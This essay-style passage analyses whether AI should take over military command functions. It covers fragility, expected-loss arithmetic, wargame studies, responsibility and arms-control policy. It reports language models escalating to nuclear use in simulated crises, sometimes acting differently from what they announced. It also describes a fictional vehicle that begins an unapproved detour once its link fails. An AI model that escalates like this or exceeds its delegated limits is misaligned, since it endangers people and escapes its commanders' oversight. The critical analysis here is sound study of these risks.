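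Machine learning handles such surprises badly because it interprets new observations through old ones. Simpson and colleagues give the example of an AI that sorts an enemy's past behaviour into four clusters, each with a label such as "probable attack". A new observation gets the label of the nearest cluster. If the enemy opens the war in a way that resembles none of the four, the system may still apply one of the labels. It may also assign that label high confidence, because many classifiers assign higher confidence to observations further from the boundary between two labels, even those far from all the training data.

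Taleb calls this kind of error the "Platonic Fold". A model leaves out details to keep a complex situation manageable, and some of those details turn out to matter. In much of civilian life, the designers could correct the model after the first bad result, but at theatre level that result may be a war that nobody can undo. Simpson and colleagues therefore ask whether automating decisions about deadly force at 99% confidence really improves command when the other 1% is likely to have irreversible consequences.

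They conclude that command becomes more fragile each time it hands AI a function that needs context and judgement. They would still automate functions that are complicated but not complex. Scheduling cargo flights is complicated because it involves many aircraft, routes and loads. Predicting an enemy's next move is complex because an enemy, unlike a cargo load, changes its behaviour to defeat the other side's plans.

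### Updates and synthetic data

Engineers can try to address this fragility by running one version of a model while they train its replacement on newer data. Simpson and colleagues answer that a constantly updated model can still be wrong, because each update adds only what the sensors have detected. Updates made in peacetime therefore contain no data from the first day of a war.

Engineers can also train the system on synthetic data, which are artificial examples, often from simulations. A very detailed simulation is hard to validate and prepares the system for a narrow set of scenarios. A more abstract one covers more scenarios but includes the designers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight. If the enemy then fights differently, the system will misidentify the enemy's strategy. Simpson and colleagues quote a warning from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that algorithms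 trained on strategic simulations without "physics to fall back on" may be useless in reality.

Simulation is much more useful for training when physics governs the outcome. A simulated missile must follow the same laws of motion as a real one, so an air-defence battery can learn a good deal from simulated tracks. Designers have no comparable law for predicting how a government will react to losing an aircraft carrier.

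Simpson and his co-authors wrote in 2021, before large language models became common in defence work. These models learn from a wide range of text, including military history and theory, so they have more to draw on than four clusters of observations. But this breadth does not guarantee a sensible response to a new situation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that models sometimes recite history when they appear to be reasoning about it.

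### Flash crashes

A wrong model does more damage when it acts faster than people can intervene. Simpson and colleagues borrow a comparison between automated command and automated share trading from a 2018 book by R. Wallace. In a flash crash, trading programs react to one another so quickly that prices collapse before any trader can stop them. In the military equivalent, two highly automated forces would fall into high-intensity war after milliseconds of instability.

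Suppose one side's software misclassifies an exercise as preparations to attack and disperses that side's missile launchers. The other side's software detects the movement, classifies it as preparation for a first strike and jams the opponent's radar. The first side's software now has real evidence of hostility. Both programs have followed their rules, and each has made the other's mistaken prediction come true.

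The analogy fits cyber operations and automatic defences better than it fits a whole campaign. Ships take days to move and political leaders can hold forces back, so most wars could not start in milliseconds. But the analogy understates how hard military errors are to reverse. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the worst trades, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

### From sense-making to theatre decisions

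Simpson and colleagues accept a role for AI in command, and they place functions on a spectrum according to how much harm a failure could cause. Sense-making is at the safer end because people add context before anyone acts on the result. A headquarters can also run separate algorithms on video, photographs and documents, so if one misses a column of tanks, another may find it. Decisions carry more risk, which rises from the tactical level of a single engagement through the operational level to the strategic level of the whole war.

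For strategic decisions they favour critical-event logic, in which the trigger is an event. The rule should account for how urgently command must respond and how bad a failure would be. This seems to fit better than a workload trigger, since a commander may be rested when facing a decision that could start a war and exhausted when only approving fuel deliveries.

They illustrate the rule with two decisions about hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. When defending against an incoming volley, speed matters more than strategic context, and doing nothing would be so harmful that "the risk of being wrong may be worth full AI control". Approving a hypersonic attack depends more on context than on speed, so they would not give AI that decision on the same terms.

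Keeping a human in the loop for the attack would not remove the danger, because the commander's picture of the enemy would still come partly from AI sense-making. A confident forecast may also lead people to take more risks, and Simpson and colleagues support this with research on financial forecasting and risky decisions. A general told that an attack has a 99% chance of success may approve one she would have refused without the number.

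### What a 1% error rate costs

A 1% error rate sounds small for one decision, but it accumulates. If a system makes 100 independent decisions, its chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

It is generous to assume that software errors are independent. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times will not reveal them. In the extreme case, 100 batteries running one program are either all right or all wrong. The chance of any error is only 1%, but the error happens at all 100 batteries at once. The average is still one error per 100 decisions, as it is when batteries err independently, but the force is far more fragile because it could survive one failed battery much more easily than 100.

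The hypersonic pair can also be put into numbers. Suppose that doing nothing about an incoming missile costs 100 units and that a wrong interception costs 500. At a 1% error rate, the expected cost of letting the machine decide is:

0.01 × 500 = 5

That is far below 100, so delegation is the better choice, and it would remain so at any error rate below 20%. The result is more sensitive to the size of the loss from a mistake. If a wrong interception could destroy an airliner, with a loss of 50,000, the expected loss would be 500 and doing nothing would be better.

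Suppose a wrong hypersonic attack causes a loss of 100,000. A machine with a 1% error rate has an expected loss of 1,000, but so does a human with the same error rate. The severity of the mistake is therefore not by itself a reason to keep a human in charge.

Any difference between the commander and the machine matters more when errors are severe. If waiting for the commander adds a loss of 50, her error rate needs to be only 0.05 percentage points below the machine's to justify the wait. The wait could also be justified if her errors were easier to correct. Suppose she errs as often as the machine, but someone catches half of her errors in time to reduce the loss from each to 10,000. Her expected loss then falls from 1,000 to 550.

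The fragility argument therefore holds only if humans err less often than machines in unprecedented cases, or in ways that are easier to reverse. Overall accuracy scores would not show whether this is true. If one decision in 1,000 is unprecedented, getting every such decision wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in ordinary cases | 0.95% | 2% |
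| Error rate in unprecedented cases | 50% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected loss per 1,000 decisions | about 51,000 | about 32,000 |

In the last row, an error is assumed to cause 100 units of harm in an ordinary case and 100,000 in an unprecedented one. The human makes twice as many errors overall as the machine but is still the better choice. If her error rate in unprecedented cases were also 50%, the machine would be slightly better.

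Nobody has measured these rates for decisions about war, and it may be impossible. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares AI advice on going to war with encryption. A navy may learn that its code has failed when the enemy acts on its messages. But if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI interpreted troop movements as an attack, the strike removes most of the evidence about what those troops would have done.

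### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to study unprecedented decisions by putting language models into invented crises. Later studies followed the design that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

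A later experiment suggested that users can adjust the tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that game with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76, a fall of 57%, and ended nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because they measured restraint but not whether countries achieved their aims, and a model that never escalates may also fail to answer a real attack.

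*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

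GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaved with one.

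The game itself may have encouraged escalation. When League and Dawson let AI players set their own goals in a border dispute, the players found ways to avoid war, even after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so it is unclear which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat.

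Models chose nuclear weapons less often in larger experiments with single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with variations that produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model.

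These models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same software the same question and bring their commander very different advice. The most consistent model, Gemini, was also the most likely to choose nuclear use, so selecting a model for consistency would not solve the problem.

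A model's answer can change with features that should not matter, such as language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its rival without fear of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and that an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation.

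This sensitivity supports the fragility argument more directly than the nuclear launches do, because the launches happened in artificial games, one of which was designed to make launching the winning move. In an unprecedented crisis, the software will receive a combination of wording, deadline and goal that nobody has tested, so a commander should expect its advice to depend partly on details that have nothing to do with the enemy.

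### Comparisons with human players

These results would count against machines only if people did better. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and their scenarios, like most of the others, have no correct answer to score against. The experiments that include people mostly measure how closely models resemble them.

The largest early comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. This was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models could be more aggressive than the humans, but there was no clear pattern across the whole game.

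The models' lack of variety may matter more for fragility. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate teams of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", and the choices did not differ significantly. Simulated discussions among team members kept up what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". A human staff can include someone who thinks the plan is a mistake and says so. If simulated advisers all agree because one model produces them, a commander gains little by consulting several of them instead of one.

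*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students, rather than experts, from American MBA programmes in four simulations. The models picked the same action as the humans 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and about 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both humans and models chose more severe actions as the crises developed, and the humans ranked around the middle of the models in severity.

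Agreement fell in the second round partly, and perhaps largely, because the wildfire simulation, which produced the highest agreement of the four, had only one round. The fall therefore may not mean that models and people diverge as events become less familiar. Solopova and colleagues also note that agreement does not measure quality, so a model that departs from the students' choices may be making better ones.

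Other evidence is mixed. Rivera and colleagues cite research from long before language models existed, in which computer models escalated more than human players. But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes hundreds of more structured AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose a theatre-level war, and the author had reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

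No leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, which is a better record than models have in most of the simulations. Payne suggests that fear may help explain this, as it did for Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack an equivalent. He also warns of survivorship bias. There have been few such crises in eighty years, and people may have been lucky.

Simpson and colleagues concede that human commanders also struggle with new situations, and that lessons from military history can make those situations harder to think about. The premise that people make fewer errors than AI in unprecedented cases is therefore plausible but unproven. The claim that their errors are easier to recover from seems stronger, because commanders differ from one another, subordinates can object, and the process usually takes long enough for someone to notice a mistake. That advantage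 disappears if everyone in the headquarters relies on the same software.

### When slowness is the danger

Allowing time to correct errors also gives the enemy time to act. Lacey (2026) predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people), which he expects by 2035 at the latest.

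In the expected-loss example, the commander's slowness counts as a loss from waiting for her. The machine's expected loss from a wrong attack was 1,000, so even a commander who never made a mistake could reduce the expected loss by only 1,000 by deciding herself. If the loss from waiting is greater than that, the machine should decide. Lacey is in effect claiming that the loss from waiting will soon be this high for nearly every important decision in a battle's opening phase.

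That may become true of missile defence and electronic warfare, where there is already very little time to act. It seems much less likely to be true of a decision to start or widen a war, because a country can usually wait a few hours and still be able to act. Speed also does not correct a mistaken picture of the enemy. If both sides have fast systems, the side with the worse model may just lose sooner.

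Urgency may also change the machine's behaviour, as deadlines apparently did for GPT-5.2. If other systems behave similarly, peacetime tests will predict their behaviour least well in the emergencies where the case for handing over a decision is strongest. Designers should at least test a system under the same time pressure that would trigger the handover.

### Small errors with large consequences

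A single tactical failure usually does less harm than a strategic one, so tactical functions look safe to delegate when functions are ranked by level. But Simpson and colleagues say that tactical effects can cascade upward. For example, if a battery mistakenly shoots down an airliner carrying a neighbouring country's foreign minister, the error is tactical, but the theatre commander may have to fight a second war.

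Tactical decisions are also far more numerous. Lacey reports that an AI-supported targeting system enabled American forces to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. If 1% of that many strikes hit the wrong target, there would be about 130 errors, or more than three a day. If one error in a thousand drew in another state, the chance that at least one of the 130 would do so would be about 12%.

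An enemy may mistake an error for a deliberate act. Payne's games included random accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model was informed of the accident, and to its opponent the action looked like deliberate escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. On two of the three occasions when a player reached all-out nuclear war, the model had chosen a less aggressive action and an accident raised it to that level. The accidents were part of the design, so their frequency is not evidence of how often real systems malfunction, but they show how little room for error remains once both sides have escalated that far.

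Taleb advises relying on many small systems instead of one whose failure would be disastrous. For air defence, this might mean giving each battery its own classifier and limiting how many interceptors it can fire without approval. The batteries would need different software, or at least different training data, because otherwise they could all fail in the same way. One drawback is that this variety makes maintenance and training harder.

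### Stressing the system on purpose

Simpson and colleagues want command systems to be "antifragile", Taleb's word for something that improves when it suffers shocks. An antifragile system learns from a shock and prepares for a worse one, whereas a resilient system only returns to normal. They propose that a force attack its own system to learn these lessons, since it can't wait for a real war.

A "chaos team" would look for extreme or unlikely scenarios in which the AI fails. At the battery, the team might combine thirty decoys with an airliner whose transponder has stopped working, then cut the link to the second radar. If the software classified the airliner as a missile, engineers would work out why, decide what the software should have done, and retrain it on that scenario and harsher versions. Another AI could do some of the searching, with a reward for each scenario that makes the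 first AI fail.

They would also stress-test the whole organisation. Chaos engineering, a practice from the software industry, means deliberately breaking parts of a working network to find out whether the rest keeps running. A headquarters could disable its planning software partway through an exercise to see whether the staff can continue without it. This would test the people who have to take functions back and keep them in practice.

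The proposal is sensible, but they have not tried it in their work, and testing has limits. Suppose a system passes 300 independent stress tests without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But the result applies only to situations like those in the tests, and an enemy who avoids those situations can make it irrelevant.

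Simpson and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a force has far more data about itself than about its enemy. A chaos team drawn from the same headquarters will also tend to share its assumptions. Outsiders, foreign officers and people with experience of the likely enemy could widen the range of scenarios. At theatre level, experts may also disagree about what the AI should have done, and engineers cannot retrain a system to give the right answer until somebody decides what it is.

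## Judgement and responsibility: whether some functions must stay human

People would still disagree about AI in command even if experts agreed on the right answer to every test, because many think some functions should stay with humans however well machines score. They usually argue either that only people can supply the aims a decision is meant to serve or that only people can be held responsible for the harm it causes.

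### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay base their case for keeping some functions human on the decision-maker's aims. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) treats AI as an inexpensive source of prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information. Labelling a radar track and forecasting where it will go are both predictions in this sense. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, a decision also includes data about the situation, judgement about which action best fits the decision-maker's goals and values, and the action itself.

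When AI makes prediction easier, people use more of it, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that decisions also require. Both may be scarce in war, where enemies falsify data and headquarters disagree about aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), they describe human judgement as a strategic liability as well as a strength, partly because a force that depends on judgement gives its enemy a motive to confuse or divide the people who supply it.

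They sort military tasks by whether the data are good and whether the aim is clear. Where both are true, as in much supply work, a force can automate the decision. Where the data are good but the aim is hard to specify, machines can predict while people judge. Automation is premature where the aim is clear but the data are poor, and people must decide where the data are poor and the aim is unclear.

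A short calculation shows how this division would work in the missile-defence battery. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that a track is a missile. Firing at something harmless costs *W*, and holding fire against a missile costs *M*. The officer should fire when:

p > W / (W + M)

If *M* is 100 and *W* is 500, she should fire at any track rated above about 83%. If the nearby airport is open and a mistake could destroy an airliner, *W* might be 50,000, and the threshold rises to 99.8%. She would then hold fire on a track rated 95%, which she would have fired at in the first case. A better classifier would give her a more accurate *p*, but it would not help her set *W*.

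### Where prediction and judgement mix

The formula works because somebody has already decided what the software should predict. That decision is easy for missiles, which are physical objects. For a strike against people, a classifier might estimate the probability that a man is a fighter. Before engineers can train it, somebody has to decide whether a driver who delivers food to a militia counts as a fighter. This is a judgement about whom the force may kill, and a team labelling data may make it months before any commander sees a score. A commander who then sets the threshold at 99% is choosing how sure she must be that a man meets the team's definition of a fighter.

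The law of war also mixes prediction with judgement. Commanders must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Software might predict the number of civilian deaths, but deciding whether the harm is excessive takes judgement. Assessing the military advantage takes both prediction and judgement, because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next.

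Planning is even harder to separate, because people often discover what they want by looking at their options. A general may value speed above everything until she sees that the fastest plan means abandoning a town. If the software has discarded the slower plans because she asked for speed, she may never learn that one of them could have spared the town.

A sceptic could add that a machine can predict judgement too. Software could study a colonel's last thousand decisions and learn when she would fire, and it might apply her values more consistently than she does when tired. This objection weakens Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument but does not defeat it. The colonel's values would still determine whether the software was right, so a person would still have to supply the aims, but she could do so in advance instead of judging each launch. She would need to judge individual cases only where nobody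 could state the aims well enough beforehand, which is common in decisions about a whole campaign and less common in missile defence.

### Who answers for the harm

The argument from responsibility bears more directly on individual decisions. It has three premises:

1. Somebody must answer for each use of force.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can answer only for what he or she could understand and influence.

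If all three are true, every use of force needs a person who understands it and can influence it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine itself could be blamed, and rejected each.

Few people dispute that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. The law of war places duties on states and individuals. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) includes the principle that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the principle but adds that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the talks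 said that without human control, it may be impossible to establish who is responsible for a war crime.

The premise that somebody must answer for a launch is ambiguous, because answering can mean explaining it, paying compensation or taking the blame. If the battery shoots down an airliner, the state can investigate the error and compensate the families even if no individual did anything wrong. Courts usually reserve criminal blame for people who intended the harm or recklessly ignored the risk. A person who understood each launch is needed if it is wrong to kill people in a way that nobody could be blamed for, but not if the main aims are compensation and fewer errors.

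The third premise has the most consequences for function allocation. The officer in the approval-only battery can influence each launch but understands little about it, so her authority to fire does not satisfy the premise on its own. She also needs to do enough of the sense-making to judge a recommendation, such as part of the classification work or an independent check of the track. The argument therefore supports keeping several related functions with the same person, but gives little support to reserving only the decision to fire.

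Keeping people responsible may also lead to more deaths. Suppose that over a long war the software, firing alone, would hit four airliners and human officers would hit ten. A strict defender of the argument has to accept the loss of six more airliners so that somebody can answer for each one. The passengers would presumably choose the software if asked beforehand. Defenders sometimes reply that people take more care when they expect to answer for their actions. That may be true, but the figure of ten already reflects that care.

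### Dividing the duty

In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same title as Devitt's paper, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that no responsibility gap exists, because the decisions people make leading up to any use of an autonomous weapon always form a chain of responsibility. The UN group's 2025 draft also spreads duties widely, from testing and training to investigating incidents. In the battery, people might divide these duties as follows.

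| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Designers | Finding out how the classifier fails, and disclosing it |
| Testers | Making the trials resemble the place of use |
| Staff | Limiting the targets, area, hours and number of launches |
| Commander | Choosing to use the automatic mode, given the known risk |
| Officer on duty | Stopping the system if she sees signs of an error |

Such a chain shows that people took part, but some may have understood very little. Suppose the designers report that the classifier mislabels one in 10,000 airliners whose transponders have failed. The testers confirm the figure, and the commander accepts the risk because she expects a raid. The officer has eight seconds to decide and sees nothing wrong, and the battery destroys an airliner. All of them acted with care, but none knew that this particular launch was aimed at an airliner.

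Critics would call this a responsibility gap, but it also resembles an ordinary accident. Armies already accept that a well-made shell sometimes falls short through no one's fault. The commander understood the risk she was taking, and an investigator can ask her whether the expected raid justified it.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a responsible person must understand each launch or only the risk of launches like it. If understanding the risk is enough, commanders can delegate much of the use of force, provided someone has measured that risk honestly. The law does not clearly settle the question, because it requires those who plan an attack to assess it, but lawyers disagree about how many separate engagements one attack can include. Understanding the risk seems sufficient for a battery that defends a known area for a few hours against missiles like those in its trials,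 but not for the unprecedented cases in the fragility argument, where nobody has measured the risk.

### Mission command

Armies have long held commanders answerable for their subordinates' decisions. Under mission command, a superior states what a force must achieve and why, and subordinates choose the means. The Prussian army developed the idea about 150 years ago as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command, and the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand forces also say they follow it, although they apply it differently.

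The superior's main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Suppose a brigade commander orders a captain to hold a bridge until midnight so that the enemy cannot cross the river. If the enemy appears at a ford two kilometres away, the captain should move some of his soldiers there without waiting for a new order. Under Australian doctrine, this "disciplined initiative" is a duty.

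When a commander delegates a decision to a captain, both can answer for the result. If the captain is ordered to hold a ford and shells a village to do it, a court can try him for the shelling, while the commander answers for the order and for trusting him with it. If software makes that choice instead, the court has nobody to try for it, so either the commander takes on the captain's share of the responsibility or nobody does.

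Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. In that assessment, competence and risk acceptance apply, shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some contexts, and mutual trust does not apply. The rating for risk acceptance is doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues base it on a machine's ability to quantify risk, but if a vehicle's software calculates a 20% chance of ambush on a road, the passengers bear that risk and the commander has to justify taking it.

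### From meaningful control to meaningful command

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known standard in the debate over autonomous weapons, though it has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that most versions share:

- a trained operator who receives clear and reliable information
- a way to intervene, with enough time to use it
- a system that designers have tested for predictability and reliability
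- a framework of accountability covering the system's whole life

They consider the standard unsuitable for war. Continuous supervision needs a data link, which an enemy can jam, and it removes much of the speed that makes autonomous machines attractive. They also find it paradoxical to build such machines and then prevent them from acting autonomously.

They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander gives the machine a mission, as she would a subordinate, and it decides how to carry it out within her intent. They summarise this as "human command, AI-supported control", which matches the Australian concept's distinction between command and control. Devitt's advance control directives cover scenarios that planners have rehearsed, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want the commander's intent to guide the machine in unrehearsed situations. The machine could also delegate parts of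 its mission to other machines.

The machine's designers would give it constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations a commander has to weigh, rather than try to predict each action. Commanders would train with it to learn its limits. This makes the proposal more flexible than a list of permitted actions, but also more dependent on the machine interpreting a few sentences correctly.

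### Evacuating a wounded soldier

The chapter illustrates the proposal with a fictional battle. An enemy munition leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, and sending a human team would take soldiers out of the fight, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track that debris may block, and a well-hidden but steep path that could use up the vehicle's energy.

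The commander chooses the covered track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify her and recommend what to do.

On a 60-minute journey, 5% is three minutes. The vehicle slows down on the dry track to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. It informs the commander, who agrees. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%, or a little over four minutes. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and starts the detour without waiting. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

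Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working much as it would between people. The outcome supports their view, since the extra delay was about a minute and waiting for a signal might have been worse for the patient. But the commander heard of the detour only after it had begun, when she could only stop it or turn the vehicle back, so she did not authorise it in any useful sense.

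Her order was also ambiguous. Read literally, it only required the vehicle to notify her, which it tried to do. But Hepworth and colleagues call the 5% figure a limit on delegation and the detour "originally unapproved", so they apparently meant that the vehicle needed her consent. The vehicle repeated the mission and its main constraints back to her before leaving, but this did not remove the ambiguity. It is also unclear whether the 7% includes the earlier slowing. If not, the total delay was 9–10%, about twice the 5% she had in mind.

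Because the vehicle gained freedom when it lost contact, an enemy who knew this could jam the link, block the track and have soldiers waiting on the detour. The commander could reduce the danger with a more exact order, such as "If you cannot reach me for two minutes, you may add up to 10%. Beyond that, stop under cover." But each such clause makes the order more like one of Devitt's directives and leaves less to the machine's interpretation of the commander's intent.

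If the detour had led into a minefield and the soldier had died, the commander could answer for using the vehicle and for her vague order. The designers could answer for software that relaxed its limits when the link failed. Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the military unit as a whole, including its controls and norms. A unit can investigate a death and change its procedures, but nobody could be blamed for the choice at the fallen tree in the way a human driver might have been. Having nobody to blame for that choice seems acceptable for the sake of a rescue under fire. It would be much harder to accept if the vehicle had been armed and had fired on people at a roadblock. The vignette does not include such a decision, although the chapter lists the intent to harm among the main differences between military robots and others.

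### Machines that direct people

The commander in the vignette directs a machine that does the physical work. Writers on human-machine teams call this arrangement a centaur, after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke forecast the reverse in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), with AI directing and people carrying out its decisions. They name this arrangement after the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body.

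They reason that AI is improving faster at interpreting information and choosing actions than robots are at soldiers' physical work, such as searching a building. If software decides better than officers, an army that leaves officers in charge will lose more battles and more soldiers. Commanders would then have both a moral and a military reason to let the software direct soldiers. Abbass rates human control as low in this arrangement.

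The forecast seems more plausible for infantry than for war in the air or at sea, where uncrewed vehicles can do more of the physical work. It also faces resistance from soldiers. In a 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Sparrow, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed robots than in teams directed by machines. That preference might weaken if minotaur units suffered fewer casualties, and armies do not usually let soldiers choose their commanders.

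Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would not rule out minotaurs, because generals could set the aims and let software direct the troops who pursue them. The responsibility argument is a more serious objection. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, which they can do only if they understand what an order is for. A soldier directed by software to leave a box on a certain roof may not know that he is helping to attack a hospital.

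### American weapons policy

Existing rules rarely assign a specific function to humans. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, which binds the defence department and its personnel, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow appropriate levels of human judgement. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or seek further input from an operator.

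Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The forces could therefore field a missile-defence battery at an airbase without senior review, even if it classifies and ranks targets and fires by itself while an officer watches. The revision ordered in June 2026 may change these requirements.

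### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

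The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers fewer functions than the 2022 commitment, which also requires a human role in informing the president, and therefore in the warning process. If an AI system falsely reported an incoming attack and a president ordered retaliation, the joint statement would still be satisfied, because a human made the decision. The 2022 commitment comes closer to satisfying the responsibility argument, although a person can be involved in a warning without being able to check it.

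These are statements of national policy rather than treaties, and a later government could abandon them. Russia joined neither the three-country commitment nor the joint statement with China.

### The Geneva talks

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a rule that all the others support. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report in September 2026.

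The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting that month. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it includes a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The December 2025 draft shows the kind of measures states had been discussing, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and making sure that people can deactivate it in time. The only function the draft explicitly reserved for a human was the assessment of legal obligations.

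States weakened the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. These cuts make it harder to assign responsibility, because investigators who cannot trace what the software did will struggle to establish who was at fault.

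States also disagree about what the remaining words require. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The United States has argued that human control is not in itself a requirement of the law of war. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Britain accepted this point but replied that human control is essential for complying with that law. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form. Under Russia's approach, a government could decide for itself that the approval-only battery has enough human control.

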